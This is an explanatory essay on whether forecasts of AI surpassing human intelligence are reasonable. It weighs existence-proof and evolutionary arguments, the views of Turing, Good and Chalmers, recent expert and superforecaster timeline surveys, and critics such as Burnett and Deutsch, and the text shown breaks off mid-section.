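# Is the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence a reasonable forecast or an expression of ignorance about the brain?

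## What the claim says and what the charge of ignorance means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s some researchers have expected such machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, and several heads of AI companies now expect it within a few years. Critics, including some neuroscientists, answer that scientists know too little about how the brain produces intelligence for anyone to predict this. Some add that the people who make the prediction have never studied the brain closely. A smaller group holds that no machine can ever match the human mind.

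Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work a capable human can do. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Machines that "surpass human intelligence" would be superintelligent in this sense, though many writers also use the phrase loosely for AGI.

### Four claims in one sentence

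People who argue over the sentence "AI will surpass human intelligence" often have different claims in mind. There are at least four:

1. Superhuman AI is physically possible: no law of nature rules it out.
2. It will come eventually, at a date that may lie centuries off.
3. It will come in the near term, within ten years of December 2026.
4. It will come from present methods, that is, from larger and improved versions of the neural networks behind today's AI systems.

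Whatever happens by 2036 happens eventually, and whatever happens must be possible. The probabilities of a consistent forecaster therefore obey an ordering:

P(by 2036) ≤ P(eventually) ≤ P(physically possible)

The claim about present methods implies that superhuman AI is possible and will come, but it does not imply a date. Present methods might take another forty years, and a method that nobody has thought of yet might take only five.

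A neuroscientist might regard the brain as a physical organ that obeys ordinary chemistry. She knows of no physical law that rules out a machine that does the same job better, so she puts the chance that one is possible at 99%. She sees a 90% chance that a civilisation that keeps doing research will eventually build one. But she thinks today's networks lack some mechanism that no one has identified, and that finding it will take several decades. She therefore gives a 5% chance to superhuman AI by 2036 and a 10% chance to present methods ever producing it. Her position is consistent, but hard to classify in a debate between believers and sceptics.

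The closest real example is an old one from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of machines by machines, but said it did not know exactly when. It also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would "require new insight", and that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would not solve it. The institute was more agnostic about the date than opposed to an early one, but it was confident that the explosion would happen without being confident in the methods of the day.

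An argument about one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. A critic who argues that AI won't surpass human intelligence soon, because we know too little about the brain, has given no reason to think it won't happen eventually. An enthusiast might reply that human brains are physical objects that produce intelligence, so physics must allow it. This argument, known as the existence proof, supports a claim about what is possible but not about when it will happen. It also covers only human-level intelligence. To conclude that AI could go further, one must also assume that physics allows something more intelligent than the human brain.

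### What would count as surpassing

In June 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing a laboratory to build a system more powerful than the human brain. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025) objected that this phrase is impossible to clarify and has no working meaning. If power means watts, the brain runs on about 20 and a large language model (an AI system that learns from text and produces it) needs far more, so machines surpassed the brain long ago. If it means intelligence, Burnett pointed out, psychologists already struggle to measure that in a single person. He is right about the phrase as it stands, but a forecaster can make the claim testable by naming an observation that would settle it, and there are several ways to do this.

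One way to interpret the claim is to compare machines with people task by task. The CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes AGI as matching or exceeding people across *most* cognitive tasks, and quotes the head of Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, describing superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence "in every way".

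The forecast date depends on whether the claim covers "every task" or "most tasks". Machines may first beat the best human at different tasks on different dates. A forecast about "every task" concerns the latest of these dates, so a single difficult task can delay it for decades. A forecast about "most tasks" concerns a date close to the middle one. The two could be far apart because the abilities of present systems are uneven. Outlook India, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that these systems solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps.

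AI meets a definition based on occupations when it can do the whole work of a competent accountant, engineer or lawyer at least as well as the person does. A job includes much that a list of separate tasks leaves out, such as remembering what a client wanted last month or keeping several matters going at once. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CBS News that people are still better at multitasking. Hiring and wages also leave a public record, though an imperfect one, since law, cost and habit can keep a capable machine out of a job. The definition suits AGI better than superintelligence because the standard is usually a competent professional and seldom the best in the world.

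Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, prefers to measure AI by its contribution to scientific and practical progress. In a November 2026 post reported by Common Dreams, he wrote that AI could soon become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". This standard considers only the highest human achievements, so a system could meet it while failing at ordinary office work. That is consistent with Wang's own view that AI no longer lacks raw intelligence and mainly lacks "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026), which make up much of what an employer pays for.

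Discoveries also take time to check. Wang's post relied on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic working with its model Claude. ETV Bharat described the problem as solved. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, and Outlook India reported only an improvement in a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, with the hypothesis itself still open. Reports that conflict this much are weak evidence for a forecast, and even a confirmed proof would be only one result in one field.

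Without a definition, people can disagree about whether AI has already surpassed human intelligence. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* lists Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, longtime head of the chip maker Nvidia, among those who say that AGI is here, while President Trump has declared that "super intelligence" is. The article contrasts these claims with Pearl's verdict that deep learning has produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Pearl wrote that in 2018, before any of the systems Brockman and Huang had in mind existed, so it is weak evidence about those systems. But his complaint was that such programs fit curves to data and do not grasp cause and effect, and someone who defines intelligence as grasping cause and effect could make the same complaint today about a machine that outperformed every human professional.

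### Neurons and networks

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and about 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). That is more than a thousand connections per neuron. At most of these connections, called synapses, one cell releases molecules that make the next cell more or less likely to fire, or send a brief electrical pulse down its length. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Neuroscientists still think the brain learns in large part by adjusting its connections.

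Neurons vary greatly in shape, in the signals they send and in the effects of those signals. Slower-acting molecules called neuromodulators spread across whole regions of the brain and change how their circuits behave. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that registers how far its body has stretched.

An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this and drops most of the detail. Each artificial neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

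output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. Everything the network has learned is stored in the weights, which play roughly the same role as the strengths of synapses in the brain.

Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. The computer measures how wrong the network's output is, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes w × input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 2.6 and the output rises to 5.2. A second step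 takes w to 2.92 and the output to 5.84. Further steps bring w closer to 3, the value that gives the right answer, without a programmer having to enter it.

Large networks use the same procedure on a vast number of weights at once. Backpropagation, an algorithm that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularized in a 1986 paper, finds the slope for every weight efficiently, even when the network has many layers. Researchers used networks with three layers in the 1990s and with dozens or hundreds in the 2010s, after they learned to run the calculations in parallel. Much of the progress since then has come from bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Engineers choose the architecture (the parts of the network, how they connect and how they learn), the training data and the measure of error. They do not write the solution, and they often cannot explain how it works. Quanta Magazine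 describes both brains and networks as close to "black boxes".

### Two charges of ignorance

A critic who calls the forecast ignorant may be talking about the forecaster or about the state of science, and these are different accusations.

The charge of ignorance is that the forecaster does not know neuroscience. Burnett makes this charge in his essay and also suspects the forecaster's motives, since he presumes that talk of machines surpassing the brain raises Meta's share price and attracts newspaper readers. Even if all this is true of a particular executive, it has no bearing on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2036, just as a gambler's ignorance of meteorology has no bearing on whether it will rain tomorrow. It does affect how much to trust his forecast. If he would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, his announcement is not evidence either way, and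 a listener should keep the view she held before hearing it rather than conclude that superintelligence is far off.

Whom to trust also depends on which knowledge is relevant. If building AGI requires understanding the brain, a neuroscientist is a better guide than an engineer who has never studied it. But if AGI can be built through gradient descent and computing power, the neuroscientist may be the one outside her field.

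The charge against the science is that *nobody* knows how the brain produces intelligence. Unlike the charge against the forecaster, this is a claim about the world that can bear on whether the forecast is true. It is also largely fair. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single cells, and the visual system is among the networks they understand best, but they have no agreed account of how the whole brain produces thought. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are also divided over whether large AI models that predict the brain's responses will help explain how brains work.

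A critic who argues from this ignorance to "not in the next ten years" needs two more premises: that nobody can build a machine to match the brain without first understanding it, and that we won't understand it in time. (Ignorance might also make every predicted date unreliable, early or late, but that is a separate argument.) The first premise is the one in dispute, and the two founding papers on the subject took opposite sides on it.

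### The claim from 1950 to 2026

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether "imaginable" computers could do well at this game, rather than the computers of his day, and so separated what is possible from what present methods can do. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Such a performance would fall well short of superhuman intelligence, though Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

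Turing did not think that anyone had to understand the brain before building an intelligent machine. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how it worked, because they had used a largely experimental method. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write the program by hand. So he proposed to build something simpler, like a child's mind, and teach it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the pupil. He granted that there were mysteries about consciousness but doubted that anyone had to solve them to answer his question. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view and offered it as a conjecture.

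In 1951 Turing went further, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and added that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, 2015).

The statistician I. J. Good gave the claim its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and the intelligence of man would be "left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be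 the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition, but the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* restores it.

Good agreed with the critics about the brain. He wrote that to design such a machine "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and much of his paper develops a theory of how groups of neurons work together, modified from one of Hebb's. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He still judged such a machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

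The twentieth century ended without Good's machine or one that met Turing's more modest test. These failed predictions are evidence against setting confident dates, whether or not the forecaster thought we had to understand the brain first. They are not evidence against the claim that such machines are possible or will eventually be built.

For some time afterwards, many specialists thought the subject fanciful. In the mid-2010s, The New Yorker published *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The profile reported that many prominent researchers considered his basic views implausible. One reason was that AI could then barely guide a robot to open a door.

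Ten years later, the near-term claim had moved to the centre of the industry. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI and noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Readers took the title as a deadline. The forecasters later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

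In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, and CBS News asked other experts how near it was. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark said the new development was "that we're getting so close to being outsmarted". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said today's systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and West thought matching the full range of human skills would take years, if not decades. On 22 November Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams, in the same report, quoted Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a theoretical physicist at the University of New Hampshire, who said there was no risk that it was coming.

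## The case that surpassing human intelligence is a reasonable forecast

People who expect machines to surpass human intelligence start from the premise that the brain is a physical object and is intelligent, which most of their critics accept. They infer that engineers can build another intelligent object, and they see no reason for machines to stop at the human level. They agree much less about when machines will surpass humans.

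### The existence proof

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, gave the argument in a very short form in a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer could not do the same things. Written out as premises, his argument is:

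1. The human brain produces human intelligence.
2. It does so by computing.
3. A digital computer can, in principle, carry out any computation that a brain can.
4. Therefore a digital computer can, in principle, produce human intelligence.

The bare existence proof requires only the first premise and the assumption that the brain is a physical object. Someone who denies that the brain is a computer can accept both and still expect people to build an intelligent machine one day, perhaps from something other than silicon chips.

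None of these premises is about timing, so the argument was as sound in 1950, when no computer could have run the necessary program, as it is today. Sutskever made a separate judgement when he told his audience that AI would do everything people can do in perhaps three, five or ten years. That judgement did not rest only on present methods, since in late 2024 he had indicated that the scaling principles behind earlier progress had reached their limits and that the field needed new approaches.

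The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the case out step by step so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He divided it into three claims. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. That will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. And that in turn will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He offered two arguments for human-level AI. One of them relies on whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer:

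1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulated brain would be a human-level AI.
4. So, unless something intervenes, human-level AI will exist before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. He supports the second premise by claiming that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and by pointing to biologists' steady progress in simulating living systems. The third premise follows because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious.

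Critics have denied all three premises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replied that the brain could still be a mechanism, in which case engineers could build a machine that uses the same physical processes. He thought the most important remaining objection was that something nonphysical might affect the brain in a way no machine could reproduce. He saw little evidence for this, but he would not call the matter settled "while we know as little as we do about the brain". So ignorance about the brain slightly lowers even a defender's confidence that human-level AI is possible.

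Ignorance about the brain is a stronger objection to the premise that people will be able to emulate one before long. An emulation has to copy every detail that affects behaviour, so we can't tell how hard the job is without knowing how fine those details are. Chalmers reported that most neuroscientists seemed to think the emulation-based forecasts of the time, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030, were overoptimistic.

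Chalmers defined "before long" in his argument as within centuries, and he allowed for defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He based his own estimate of the timing on other grounds. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 somewhere above one half. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

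### A blind process and a guided one

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do this, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something intervenes, they will.

Natural selection has no foresight. Mutations arise at random, and those that help their carriers reproduce become more common. If this process could produce human intelligence, engineers, who can aim at intelligence directly, should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it.

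One reply to the charge of ignorance is that evolution produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point and adds that gradient descent has also produced capable systems without anyone needing to understand intelligence. If so, a lack of understanding does not make intelligence impossible to produce. But evolution took a very long time and involved a whole planet of organisms, so its success does not show how long a search without understanding would take.

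Could engineers simply repeat the search on a computer? Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what that would cost. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at any one time, and they compressed a billion years of evolution into a run of one year. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. With that model the computer would need

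10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP per second × a speed-up of 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

Because nobody knows how much detail such a model needs, Shulman and Bostrom gave a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer they could cite reached 10¹⁶. Computers were then taking about 6.7 years to improve tenfold, so a century at that pace would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

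An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Most natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but could not tell which. They doubted that the reduction would be enough to make the computation feasible. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on a looser claim, that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to design if a blind process produced it.

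### Whether our own existence is evidence

Shulman and Bostrom also raised an objection to that looser claim. Intelligence might eventually evolve on most planets with life, or workable designs for it might be so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will see.

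A planet's observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry whether it is easy or hard to evolve. This evidence therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is also 1, so the evidence should not change anyone's mind about which hypothesis is true.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason. It follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, that observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Others add the *self-indication assumption*, that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. If a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand exist, someone who finds that she exists and uses this second assumption will think the larger group a hundred times as likely. By the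 same reasoning, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, which would save the evolutionary argument. But it would do so even against almost any amount of contrary biological evidence. Anyone who uses the assumption and gives the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must also become certain that there are. Many people will reject the assumption because of these consequences.

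Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the self-indication assumption, and they found some in other animals. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence will appear in the observers' own line of descent, but not in other animals. They imagined two hypotheses about echolocation, that it evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. People could have existed without bats, so finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by a hundred.

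Several animals only distantly related to humans have evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now use tools and communicate visually. The crow and human lineages split about 300 million years ago, yet one crow, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose lineage split from the human one about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to great apes in several respects. Because similar abilities evolved separately in these animals, the evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably does not require extraordinary luck.

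Shulman and Bostrom describe gaps in this evidence. An octopus may solve problems by methods that do not extend to human thought, much as a chess program can beat grandmasters but do nothing else. No other living species has reached the human level, although that may be because the first species to get there takes over the planet and drives its rivals to extinction. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and all of these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so neurons might owe their design to luck that selection effects hide. If artificial neurons leave out something important that real neurons do, engineers could still face the difficulty that evolution may have overcome by luck, and the critics' point about how little we know of the brain has some force here.

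The timing of human evolution supplies further evidence. Suppose that evolution had to pass through *n* steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time *t* then grows in proportion to *tⁿ*. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it appears at least as early as it did here is

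(time taken ÷ total habitable time)ⁿ.

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, out of perhaps 5.6 billion available. If it required seven wildly improbable steps, roughly one in five of the planets that produced intelligence in that window would do so this early, so Earth's timing would be unremarkable. With twenty steps, only about 1% would. Dozens of such steps are therefore unlikely given that the Earth had a billion years left. The same model suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the timing also suggests that intelligence was not very easy to evolve, since if it usually arose quickly, it would probably have appeared long before the Earth was this old.

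Some of the difficult steps in the evolution of intelligence may be irrelevant to designing a mind. If life began through a very unlikely accident, intelligent species will be rare in the universe, but engineers don't have to repeat that accident. The relevant question for AI is how hard it was for human thought to evolve from nerve cells. On that question, the evidence from animals and timing gives the evolutionary argument moderate support, but like the existence proof, it doesn't establish when AI will surpass human intelligence.

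### Why machines would not stop at the human level

Nothing so far shows that machines would surpass human intelligence. People who expect this think it would be strange for machines to stop at the human level, partly because machines have never had the same mix of strengths as people. Shulman and Bostrom noted that software was already superhuman in many fields in 2012. A machine that matched people at their last remaining advantage would already be far ahead of them at arithmetic, chess and much else.

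Chalmers's argument depends on how people build the first human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if it is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation by itself, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because if a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its makers could soon improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Machines would stop at exactly the human level only if greater intelligence were impossible, or if people could build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers thought neither very plausible, though he did not rule either out.

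A machine would also escape several limits that biology places on people:

- **Speed.** Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and computer chips go through billions of cycles in that time. A program that reasoned like a good scientist but ran ten times as fast could do a decade of thinking in a year.
- **Copying.** A trained network is a file of numbers, so its owner can run as many exact copies as the available hardware allows. Training a human specialist takes decades, and the next one has to start from the beginning.
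- **Memory.** People forget most of what they read. A computer can keep an exact record of all of it, and its owner can add more storage.
- **Size.** A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can grow for as long as someone will pay for the buildings and the electricity.

Speed and copying increase the amount of work done, which is not quite the same as increasing intelligence, and Chalmers distinguishes the two. A thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might never find a proof that one great mathematician would, and they would all have the same blind spots. Whether such copies would surpass human intelligence depends on the definition. A thousand fast copies of a good researcher could plausibly meet a definition based on contribution to scientific progress, even if none of them beat the best human at any particular task.

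To get from slightly superhuman AI to vastly superhuman AI, Chalmers relies on Good's argument that an intelligent machine could design a better one. The argument needs what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*: any gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about fifty generations. But suppose returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total then comes to

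1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21.

The process would level off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations it ran. Nobody has yet seen machines design their successors without human help for long enough to know which pattern is more accurate. If the first machine in the second series were more intelligent than any human, the last ones would be too, so a forecast that AI will surpass people does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

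Chalmers observed that the argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence either. Programming is a good candidate, because if a machine programmed better than people do, it could write one that programmed better still. Other abilities would improve as a result only as far as they are correlated with programming ability. Chalmers found such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

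### Who forecasts what

The arguments from brains and evolution don't give a date, so forecasters also use expert opinion and measured trends. The table gives some of the main results, but "AGI" and similar terms mean different things in different rows.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | even odds by 2050 | that it happens before 2100, to which they give 80% |
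| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May 2026) | the same | even odds by 2047 | the same |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2023) | unaided machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | science continues undisrupted |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2023) | machines could fully automate every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | science continues undisrupted |
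| AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo (April 2026) | automated coder | even odds by mid-2028 | not clearly stated |
| AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (April 2026) | automated coder | even odds by mid-2030 | not clearly stated |
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead (August 2026) | automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |

The most carefully worded of these questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every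 such occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, which makes about 20% overall, and somewhat less for the near term. These overall figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. The near-term estimate agrees fairly well with another answer in the same survey, in which experts gave an average chance of 11% that by 2040 the effects of AI would rank with the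 rise of humans.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that framing substantially changes the answers to surveys like the one AI Impacts ran in 2023. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when machines could fully automate every occupation. The median dates were 69 years apart, although an occupation consists largely of tasks, so at least one date must be a poor guide to what the researchers believe. The answers are also three years old, and the date for "every task" was 13 years earlier than in the survey conducted the year before.

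Forecasts also depend on who is asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. AI Impacts found a median of 2047 for almost the same milestone. People who choose to take a survey run by the forecasters behind *AI 2027* may well expect faster progress than most researchers do.

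Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also publish their own forecasts, mostly for a milestone well short of superintelligence. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone, the *automated coder*, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They expect *top-expert-dominating AI*, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to come later. In April, both Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates for an automated coder forward by more than a year because AI systems were improving at programming faster than they had expected.

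In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler way to estimate the date. It starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, or the spring of 2028.

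The result depends less on the starting value than on whether the doubling continues at the same rate. Replacing the starting uplift of 2 with 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives a date in 2030. Two other methods, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete and on the revenue of AI companies, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But all three methods extrapolate recent growth, so a general slowdown would make all of them wrong. Halstead reduced his model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for unknown problems of this kind.

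The AI Futures Project's August forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow the research. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they agree with every technical estimate.

Heads of AI companies have generally given the earliest dates, predicting AGI within five years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have a financial stake in their predictions, although some researchers at the companies are just as bullish in private. The AI Futures Project still gives their views a little weight. If nobody at these companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence that it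 was not coming by then, so it must count slightly in its favour that some of them do.

### Disagreement about when

Most of the disagreement in these forecasts is about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, under a demanding definition. The remaining 20% includes the chances that AGI arrives after 2100, that a panel cannot agree it has arrived, and that it never arrives. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Forecasts for AI that beats people at every task range from 2030 to 2047, depending on who answers.

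Individual experts are uncertain too. Murphy and Rosenberg's group found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the middle half of the panel's probability falls between 2039 and 2065.

There are reasons to be cautious about experts' agreement that AGI will probably come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who think AI has great potential may be more likely to become AI researchers, and so to appear in these surveys. Experts also can't have a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never happened, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that recent results on standard AI tests had outpaced most of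 its panel's near-term forecasts. Many of those surveyed have probably been persuaded by the same few arguments about brains, evolution and recent progress, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently.

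## The case that nobody can forecast what nobody understands

Many critics of AI forecasts object to the timetable but accept that a machine could be as intelligent as a person, and some are sure that one eventually will be. They argue that human-level AI depends on a discovery nobody has made, and that nobody can predict when a discovery will come without knowing what it is. Faster computers and higher test scores don't help predict the date if they have nothing to do with the missing discovery.

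### Deutsch on creativity

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made this argument in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) carries a shorter version. He is certain that AGI is possible because of the *universality of computation*. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can in principle imitate anything a physical object does, in any level of detail. So an ordinary computer with the right program could do what a brain does, as Sutskever also assumed.

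Universality does not explain how to write that program. In a later conversation that Walker records in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that a universal computer comes with almost none of the knowledge it needs to speak a language or solve a physics problem. Once computers are large enough, the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program. In the Aeon essay, as quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he compared building AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to "learn to fly if we build them tall enough".

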